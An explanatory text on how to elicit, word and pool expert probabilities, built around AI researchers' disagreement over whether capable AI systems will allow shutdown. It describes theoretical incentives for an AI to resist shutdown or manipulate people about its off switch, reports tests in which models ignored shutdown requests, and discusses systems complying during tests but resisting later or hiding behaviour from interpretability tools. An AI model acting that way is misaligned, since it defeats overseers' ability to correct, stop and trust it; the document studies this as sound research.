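# Eliciting, combining and reporting disagreement among AI alignment researchers

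## Why alignment researchers disagree about shutdown, and what an expert's probability means

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They disagree widely on technical questions that no experiment has yet settled, but decision-makers still need their judgment. Volcanologists and climate scientists have faced the same difficulty, and some have used expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting people to state their beliefs, usually as probabilities or ranges. Aggregation, or pooling, is the step of combining several people's judgments into a single number or distribution.

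Researchers have not settled the question of shutdown safety, which is whether a capable AI system will let people switch it off or change it. The question hardly arises for simple software, because a programmer can write a stop command and the program will stop. It becomes hard once a system is so general and autonomous that it could disable the command or persuade people not to give it.

### Theory and tests

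*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems. The paper also gives the standard argument for why a system might resist shutdown. Suppose a system chooses the action with the highest average score under a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Under almost any such function, the system can score higher by continuing to run. For example, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee cannot do so while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death.

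Rewarding an AI system for shutting down can give it a reason to influence whether people press its shutdown button. As an invented example, suppose finishing the task is worth 10 units, shutting down on command is worth 2, and the chance that someone presses the button is 50%. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A trick that cuts the chance of a press to 10%, but lowers the value of finishing the task to 9, is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the system uses the trick. If the programmers raise the shutdown reward to 20, the incentive reverses. Leaving the button alone is worth 15, but raising the chance of a press to 90%, with the same loss in task value, is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the system has reason to alarm people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that a reward set too low or too high has these effects in general. Equal rewards remove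 both incentives, but a system that is indifferent to its button also has no reason to keep it working. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, described conditions under which a system would not disable its off switch. In their model, a robot aims only to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and 40% to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a human who knows her own interests will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Her decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good, which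 it would lose by disabling the switch.

The result depends on how well the human chooses. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which still beats acting at once as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot will act without waiting if her error rate is above 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

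Later work shows that this reassurance holds in fewer cases. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the AI system see different information, the system can have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human's rationality is limited, the system's uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch intact, but not that it is sufficient. Soares and colleagues had earlier raised another objection. They imagined a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction and unsure only whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, so the uncertainty has to cover the mistake that the programmers want to correct.

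Tests on real systems have not settled the disagreement. In the latest test, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven current models failed to comply with shutdown requests during software work in roughly 1% to 4% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. Some researchers will see these failures as an early form of the behaviour the theory predicts, and others will attribute them to unclear instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an analysis of an earlier test, favours unclear instructions because the resistance vanished once the prompt said plainly that shutting down took priority, though it does not rule out self-preservation. The low rate is only mildly reassuring to someone who worries about goals that a system picks up in training, since Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt and did not test whether a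 system would try to stop people from making the request at all.

### Four sources of disagreement

When one researcher gives a claim about shutdown 5% and another gives it 70%, they may be interpreting the claim differently rather than disagreeing about AI. Suppose an AI agent receives an order to stop, spends thirty seconds saving its work, and then stops. One researcher counts the delay as resistance and the other considers it acceptable. Definitions in the literature differ much more widely. The 2015 definition of corrigibility includes honesty and the repair of broken safety measures, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), covers only cases where continuing to operate would lead to existential catastrophe, and requires only that the system shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. Two people who expect exactly the same behaviour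 from future systems could give those two versions very different probabilities, so shutdown statements need careful wording.

Researchers may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers keep much of what they know about their systems private. A researcher inside a laboratory may have watched an unreleased model respond to hundreds of stop orders, while an academic has read only the published tests. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to resolve, at least when the insider is free to share what they know.

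Researchers also differ in how much weight they give to theoretical argument, and this difference is harder to shift. A result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad examines at length, is a good example. In their model, training determines how a system behaves only in the situations it met during training. The model also assumes that every reward function consistent with that training is equally likely to be the one the system learned. For each reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is then an equally likely one that favours any given state in which the system keeps running. If there are many such states, the reward functions that favour running far outnumber those that favour shutting down, and the system will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that trained systems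 apply general lessons to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes.

His objection to that theorem is strong, but it does not show which lesson about shutdown a system will carry over, and researchers disagree about that too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that training which rewards deference could make deference stable, so that small errors correct themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training will by default produce systems that protect their own goals, and leaves the question open. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which sets out both positions, concludes that "no result currently adjudicates" between them. People therefore rely on broader views of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found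 that experts' beliefs clustered around two such views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Depending on the question, researchers' answers can reflect their values as well as their estimates of risk. Two researchers can agree that a system has a 5% chance of resisting shutdown and still disagree about whether to release it, because one gives more weight to the benefits and the other to irreversible harm. Thorstad raises a dispute of this type over a training method that makes agents neutral about how long they run. In a simple grid game, such agents pass up coins that they could have collected by running longer. How much performance is worth giving up for an agent that does not resist shutdown depends partly on how likely resistance is and partly on what one values. If a questionnaire asks whether shutdown is "a serious problem", each answer will combine these two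 judgments, and nobody will be able to separate them afterwards.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some indirect evidence on which of these matters most. It used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast and find where optimists and pessimists disagreed. It separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values, with the rest about definitions. In one pairing, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether a serious failure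 would be recoverable.

The percentages can't be assumed to hold for alignment researchers, because podcast guests are not a sample of them. The language models also had to infer about four in ten of the speakers' premises about values and definitions, which were left unstated. The general pattern is still believable, and it fits the judgment of Bengio and colleagues that experts differ over loss of control because they expect different capabilities, behaviour and uses of AI. Most of that disagreement is about what will happen, so it can be expressed as probabilities.

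### What an expert's probability means

When a researcher says "70%" about a claim on shutdown, the number is a personal probability, which measures how strongly that person believes the claim given what they know. It is not a frequency, because there is no long series of advanced AI systems of which seven in ten resisted shutdown. In betting terms, someone at 70% should regard $70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim turns out true. Two well-informed people can hold different personal probabilities without either having miscalculated.

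Experts' probabilities can still be criticized for poor calibration, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 70% to each of ten claims, about seven should prove true. But if the claims are independent, five or fewer will prove true roughly 15% of the time, so a handful of questions is weak evidence of anyone's calibration. Two forecasters can also be equally well calibrated when one knows far more than the other. Suppose ten of twenty claims are true. A forecaster who gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true. Another who gives 90% to ten claims, nine of which are true, and 10% to the other ten, one of which is true, is just as well calibrated, and these forecasts separate most of the true claims from the false ones.

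Experts use quantiles to describe their uncertainty about an unknown quantity, because a single probability is not enough. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a researcher might be asked what percentage of shutdown requests a future system will disobey in a specified test. She might give a 5% quantile of 0.1%, a 50% quantile (the median) of 2% and a 95% quantile of 30%. She then thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 2%, and has a 10% chance of being outside the range from 0.1% to 30%. Over many such questions, a calibrated person's 90% ranges miss the true value about one time in ten.

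The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Over the twenty claims, the forecaster who always said 50% averages 0.25, and the better-informed forecaster averages 0.09.

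Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose someone's real belief is *q* but they state *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what they say, so they minimize their expected score by stating *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. A person who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21; saying 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30. Using the plain distance between *p* and *x* as the penalty would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

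### Acting before the question is settled

No one can compute a Brier score for a claim about advanced AI systems until those systems have been built and tested, but people have to make decisions before then. A funder has to choose this year whether to pay for research on corrigible designs, a laboratory has to decide which permissions to give its next agent, and a regulator has to decide whether to require proof that an off switch works. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

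A hypothetical panel of six researchers assigns probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% to the same statement about shutdown. A regulator who consulted only the first three would conclude that the statement is almost certainly false, while one who consulted only the last two would conclude that it is probably true. Consulting all six keeps the conclusion from depending on who was asked, but leaves the regulator with six numbers and no obvious way to use them.

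One option is to let the panel members learn from each other. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

Another way to combine experts' answers is to give some experts more weight than others. In calibration-weighted pooling, experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do better on these questions get more weight in the average. The most widely used version is Roger Cooke's Classical Model.

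Simple averaging, or equal weighting, counts every respondent the same, however carefully they forecast. It needs no seed questions.

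## Writing a question that every respondent reads the same way

One survey of AI experts included the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Respondents can answer it quickly, but they may interpret almost every word differently. "Our AIs" might mean today's chatbots or future systems far more capable than any person. "We" might mean the company running the system, a government, or anyone with a copy on their own computer. "Can" might mean only that an off switch exists, or that it would work against a system trying to block it. "Always" doesn't specify a date, and a strict reader would reject the statement over a single failure. "If they behave badly" assumes that someone notices the bad behaviour. The statement also doesn't define what counts as turning a system off, such as whether it can stop after a delay.

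Even a respondent who resolves all of this cannot express how sure they are. Someone who agrees might be 60% or 99% confident.

### Building the shutdown statement

The organisers can replace "our AIs" with "a flagship model from one of three named companies", defining a flagship as the most capable model the company offers to the public on the day of the test. This prevents an obscure research prototype from deciding the outcome. They can then set a deadline of 31 December 2028. They can also replace "we" with a named evaluator from outside the companies, because a developer that finds resistance in its own model may not publish the result.

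Success is harder to pin down. Nobody can observe whether people "can" turn a system off in general, but an evaluator can observe whether a model interferes when someone tries. The model must also have received a plain instruction to allow its shutdown. Without one, a researcher who expects confused models and one who expects self-protective models could both predict interference. Finally, "always" becomes a threshold of 1% of runs. The result is the shutdown statement:

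> By 31 December 2028, a named outside evaluator will publish a test in which a flagship model from one of three named companies, told plainly to allow its shutdown, interferes with the shutdown in more than 1% of runs.

Agreeing with the original item was a sign of optimism, whereas giving the shutdown statement a high probability is a sign of worry. The example panel of six invented researchers introduced earlier was judging the shutdown statement.

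The statement still needs a page of definitions. "Interferes" could mean disabling the stop command, hiding a running process or arguing with the operator, and the organisers have to say which of these count. Their definition could decide the outcome, because Biyani and colleagues found failures to comply in roughly 1% to 4% of trials, which is close to the threshold.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose a model's true rate of interference is 0.5%. In a test of 100 runs, two or more cases exceed the 1% threshold, which happens by chance about 9% of the time. If the evaluator publishes twenty such tests, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about 85%. With 1,000 runs, a single test has only about a 1% chance of a false alarm. The organisers should therefore set a minimum number of runs and count only the first test of each model.

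If the evaluator publishes no suitable test by the deadline, the statement is false. The definitions should include this rule, so that a researcher who expects resistance but doubts that anyone will run the test gives a low number.

### What the precise version loses

The shutdown statement can be checked because it is about a test someone could run within about two years. The deeper worry is about systems far more capable than people, which may not exist by 2028. Even when they do, a test may reveal little, because a system that can recognise a test might comply during it and resist later. People may also need an answer before they build such a system, when there is nothing to test.

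The shutdown statement can turn out false even if the deeper worry is justified, and it can turn out true because of a clumsy model that any engineer could stop by unplugging a server. One way to find out how much the test matters to a researcher is to ask how likely it is that a far more capable system will one day defeat an attempt to shut it down, first if the shutdown statement turns out true and then if it turns out false. Suppose a researcher gives the shutdown statement 40% and answers 10% and 5% to the two questions. Her overall probability for the deeper claim should be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%. If she had answered 7% both times, the result of the test would not change her probability for the deeper claim.

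### Splitting the deeper question into parts

Organisers can also ask about the deeper claim directly, in pieces. Take the claim that by the end of 2040 a system far more capable than people will defeat its developer's attempt to shut it down. For that to happen:

1. Someone must build such a system by then.
2. Given that, a developer must try to shut one down while it has enough access to interfere.
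3. Given both, the system must try to prevent the shutdown.
4. Given all three, it must succeed.

The probability of the whole claim is the product of the four answers, provided that each answer assumes the earlier steps have happened. The main benefit of this method, called conditional decomposition, is that it shows where people disagree. Suppose one researcher answers 80%, 90%, 10% and 80%, and another answers 40%, 90%, 80% and 20%. Both products are 5.8%. If a questionnaire asked only for the total, the two would appear to agree perfectly, even though the first thinks resistance is unlikely but would usually work, and the second thinks it is likely but would usually fail.

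Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, his final estimate was above 10%, and reviewers who put their own numbers into the same model reached different totals.

Respondents can easily forget the conditions. If the second researcher answers the last question with today's systems in mind, she might say 5% rather than 20%, which would lower her total to 1.4%. Long chains also push totals down. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% on any step will reach 33% after five steps and 11% after ten, whatever the subject. And a chain covers only the route it describes. A system that copied itself to other computers before anyone tried to stop it would fall outside step 2, although most people would call that a failure of shutdown.

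For these reasons the organisers should also ask for the total directly, before showing the respondent the product. If the two differ, the respondent can decide which to change.

### How much wording changes the answers

The largest surveys of AI researchers suggest that many experts do not have firm probabilities in mind to report, which makes careful wording more important. The research project AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and is the source of the figures below. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a later edition, which collected answers in 2024.

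Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

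The dates given for these two questions are 69 years apart, though the questions seem nearly the same. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the questions differed in more than one word. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the occupations group began by considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have taken the occupations question to be about adoption, despite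 the instruction. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this mistake, describing the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 therefore misrepresents what the researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This reflects the uncertainty better, but it doesn't show that much of the spread comes from the wording.

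The format of the answer also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example the number of years until a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. On the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities, although a person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers in both formats. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

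Differences were smaller for the questions on extinction. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned wordings of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
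| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Adding a time limit lowered the mean slightly, as it should. But respondents gave higher answers for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first cannot be more probable because it is one form of the second. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large, and the 2022 edition showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. If so, the shutdown statement may have a similar effect, since it describes a model interfering with its own shutdown.

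AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods stresses that the three medians are similar, and argues that the finding of at least a 5% risk holds across wordings. This reasonably supports the claim that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the number is 5% or 10%.

Small changes to a question also make surveys hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first of the three wordings for an audience at Harvard University, adding "unimpeded" in brackets and replacing the blank space with a choice of ranges. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend and was answering more than two years later, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording. Organisers who want to compare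 their results with an earlier survey should copy its question exactly.

Wording can also affect who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective", and some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Few people seem to have quit partway, since AI Impacts counts about 95% of those who answered any question as reaching the end. But on a panel of six, one refusal would remove a sixth of the views. The shutdown statement is worded so that a sceptic can answer it without accepting anything about superhuman AI.

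### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the most extreme wording effect. In research published in 2023, it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked the same sample to give the risk as odds by filling in the X in "1 in X". Participants first saw ten examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

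The institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which had the larger effect. A list with several very rare events on it may suggest that a sensible answer is also very small. A blank followed by a percent sign may suggest a whole number between 1 and 99. To separate the effects, the institute would need four random groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

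AI Impacts doubts that the finding undermines its own survey. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a great deal about the effects of advanced AI also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, even though one would expect careful thinkers to have come across other rare events. This is a good argument against simple rounding, but a weaker one against the possibility that people with no number in mind take one from the scale in front of them.

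Alignment researchers have usually thought about AI risk before, so the answer format may affect them less than it affects college graduates. The test did not include them, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. The format probably matters little for the shutdown statement, where the lowest answer on the example panel is 2%. It matters more for rare catastrophes, and for those questions the organisers should show each answer in both forms ("0.1%, or 1 in 1,000") and ask the respondent to confirm it.

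### When the answer is not a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on LEAP, the institute's monthly survey of AI experts and other groups. The question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as if respondents had given the probability of each scenario.

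On average, experts assigned 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The institute reported these figures as probabilities and announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, if a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of 3 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 95%. Similarly, a LEAP respondent who is certain that the panel will split 23%, 49% and 28% thinks that rapid progress has no chance of coming first in the vote.

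The predicted share depends on how the panelists will vote as well as on what will happen. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that rapid progress really will be the best description of 2030. Let *a* be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share who would choose it if it were not. The share that the respondent should expect on average is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

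The expected share equals *p* for every value of *p* only when *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, meaning the panelists always recognise the right scenario. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, an expected share of 23% implies that *p* is only 5%. If *a* is 95% and *b* is 5%, the same share implies that *p* is 20%. The institute had not asked for *a* or *b*, so it could not calculate *p*.

The forum post illustrated a related point by asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. They will nearly all agree, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, the most likely share, or 51%, the average share. The average share matches the probability only because everybody can see whether a volcano has erupted. AI progress is much harder to judge. The post described the slow scenario as close to artificial general intelligence,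 while one of the report's authors replied that some people thought it had already been achieved.

That author, writing in a personal capacity, defended presenting the results as probabilities. The question used intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later judgment settles the answer. This lets organisers reward accurate answers where there is no agreed fact to check, but it relies on the group's judgment being sound. The author accepted that the report should have said "best matching", because reality might not closely resemble any of the scenarios, but maintained that with this change the numbers could be presented as probabilities.

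The defence explains why someone might ask about votes, but a vote share is still not a probability. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, after further argument from a forum user called titotal. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The same post began with a different complaint, that the scenarios included no option for little or no progress. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario. The wording does allow that reading, but respondents may still take the slowest option as a hint about what the organisers consider plausible. The organisers could have added a "slower than this" option in one line.

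Organisers of an alignment survey could easily repeat the vote-share error of confusing a predicted share with a probability. Nobody can yet check whether advanced AI can be shut down safely, so they might instead ask what share of alignment researchers in 2035 will say it can. An answer of 40% would be a forecast of opinion in the field. If the organisers also want a probability, they have to ask for one, such as the probability that more than half of the researchers will say it can.

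### Testing the wording before the panel sees it

Organisers can find many of these problems with a small pilot. AI Impacts tests its questions in think-aloud interviews, in which people take the survey while saying what they think each question means and how they are arriving at an answer. For the shutdown statement, five or six interviews with alignment researchers who will not sit on the panel would be a reasonable start. The interviewees should include people who expect resistance and people who do not, because each side may fill gaps in the wording with its own assumptions.

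The interviewer asks the researcher to read the statement, put it into their own words, and then give a probability while explaining it. The interviewer does not clarify anything until the end. If the researcher asks "Does it count if the model only complains?" or silently assumes that the test takes place inside a company, the interviewer records a fault in the wording. The interviewer can also ask what would have to happen for the probability to be twice as high. Someone who replies "if I thought the evaluator would get around to running the test" is partly forecasting whether the evaluator will run it.

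Next, the interviewer describes some invented outcomes and asks whether each would make the statement true:

- The model spends thirty seconds saving its work and then stops, in 5% of runs.
- The model interferes in 12 of 1,000 runs, but the evaluator later finds that the stop command was faulty in three of them.
- The evaluator runs the test in December 2028 and publishes it on 9 January 2029.
- The model interferes in 3% of runs, but it is an internal version that the company never releases.

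Under the current wording, the statement is false in the third case, because the evaluator must publish by the deadline. The definition of a flagship model rules out the fourth. The first two depend on what the organisers decide about delays and faulty runs. Whenever two people classify a case differently, the organisers rewrite the definition and test it on someone new, since anyone who has heard the explanation can no longer misread the statement in the same way. They stop when several interviews in a row reveal no new misreadings.

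Interviews do not catch every problem with a question's wording. AI Impacts tested its questions this way and still found a 69-year gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. It found the gap only because it randomly assigned different wordings to different people. That method needs many respondents, and the three-point gap between the two extinction questions came from groups of more than 600. With a panel of six, the organisers can instead ask each person two versions of the question a week or so apart. For example, one version could be the shutdown statement and the other its opposite, that no such test will appear by the deadline. The two answers should add up to 100%. If someone gives 40% to the first and 75% to the second, the organisers should ask why before they record either number.

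## Choosing the panel and taking private answers

Careful wording gets respondents to answer the same question, but the result also depends on who they are. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated the vague statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" very differently from academics and people in industry, so the overall figure depends on how many from each group replied.

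### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from that fellowship.

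Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the shutdown statement the mean was 2.76, with a standard deviation of 1.32, and 35% agreed. Most respondents were not neutral, even though the mean was close to the midpoint of 3. Their answers were spread almost as widely as if they had been divided evenly among all five options, which would have given a standard deviation of 1.41.

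Safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The overall mean is close to the academics' mean because about two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Weighting the three groups equally would lower it to 2.31. Either figure is defensible, since the overall mean describes the people who replied and the equally weighted mean gives each line of work the same influence. However, an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the answers can pick whichever result they prefer.

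The figure for safety researchers is based on very few people. Field does not give the size of each group, but all nine of the safety researchers' means are whole numbers divided by seven (1.29 is 9/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The industry means are all whole numbers divided by 14. The career shares that Field reports are impossible with 111 respondents but exactly match 86, including eight safety researchers. Presumably about 25 respondents stopped before the question about their career.

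If the safety group had seven members, their ratings of the shutdown statement add up to nine, so at least five strongly disagreed and none agreed. That is close to unanimous, but if one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the safety mean would have been 1.86 and the equal-group mean 2.50. The same change would move the overall mean by 0.05 at most. Giving small groups the same weight as large ones gives a few individuals a lot of influence, and here most of them had been through the same programme and may have learned the same arguments there.

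Non-response adds more uncertainty than any choice of weights. Roughly 980 of the people Field invited did not reply. If all of them agreed with the statement, 93% of those invited would agree, and if none did, 4% would. Neither extreme is plausible, but nothing in the survey narrows the range. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to answer.

The "tool" and "agent" views mentioned earlier appeared in Field's data as two clusters of correlated answers. People who thought we can always turn AIs off also tended to think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Answers to the shutdown statement also correlated with views on how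 fast to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research. People who wanted AGI "soon" rated the statement 3.4 on average, and people who thought it should never be built rated it 1.8.

Many respondents must have held a mixture of the two views, although the word "cluster" may suggest two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that threshold one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

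Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and part of the gap comes from safety researchers, who know the terms and reject the statement. Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. One short passage is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that the disagreement would disappear if everyone read the same arguments.

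### Four other surveys

Other organisers have recruited in different ways. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) put statements about alignment to a panel of researchers and then to readers of an online forum. In February of that year, the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey by University College London. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes an earlier one by the company AE Studio.

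| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | How they came to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaML, panel | 2026 | 14 named researchers | CaML approached them |
| CaML, community | 2026 | Forum readers, who cast 1,444 votes over 15 polls | They saw the polls or a link to them |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | The summit invited them, and they agreed to share their answers |
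| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | An email went to 99,516 authors chosen at random |
| Berg and colleagues | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Nearly all saw a post on the forum LessWrong |

One of CaML's statements was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to study the computations inside a model. In the community poll, 84% agreed. The panel was split, with a mean of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. With only 14 people, the standard error of the mean is about 0.7, so another panel drawn from the same pool could have averaged −1 or +2.

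The specialists on the panel may have been less sure than the forum's readers, and some of them commented that the answer depended on how developers train the system. But the panel also answered in private, while the readers answered on a public forum page, with clarifications that CaML had added after hearing from the panel.

On another statement, that work on preventing suffering on a vast scale matters more at the margin than work on existential risk, the panel averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2. CaML says that its panel was probably more interested in such suffering and in animal welfare than alignment researchers in general. Several panellists work for organisations devoted to these subjects, so the panel's answer partly reflects who was invited.

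Selection was even stronger among the 59 safety leaders. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest answer equals the median that Grace and colleagues found among published AI researchers for a similar outcome. The summit's question covered every cause and Grace and colleagues' covered only AI, but much of the gap probably comes from who attends such a meeting. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to make a career of preventing it. Selection probably also affected the leaders' median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, because people who expect AGI much later have less reason to enter the field.

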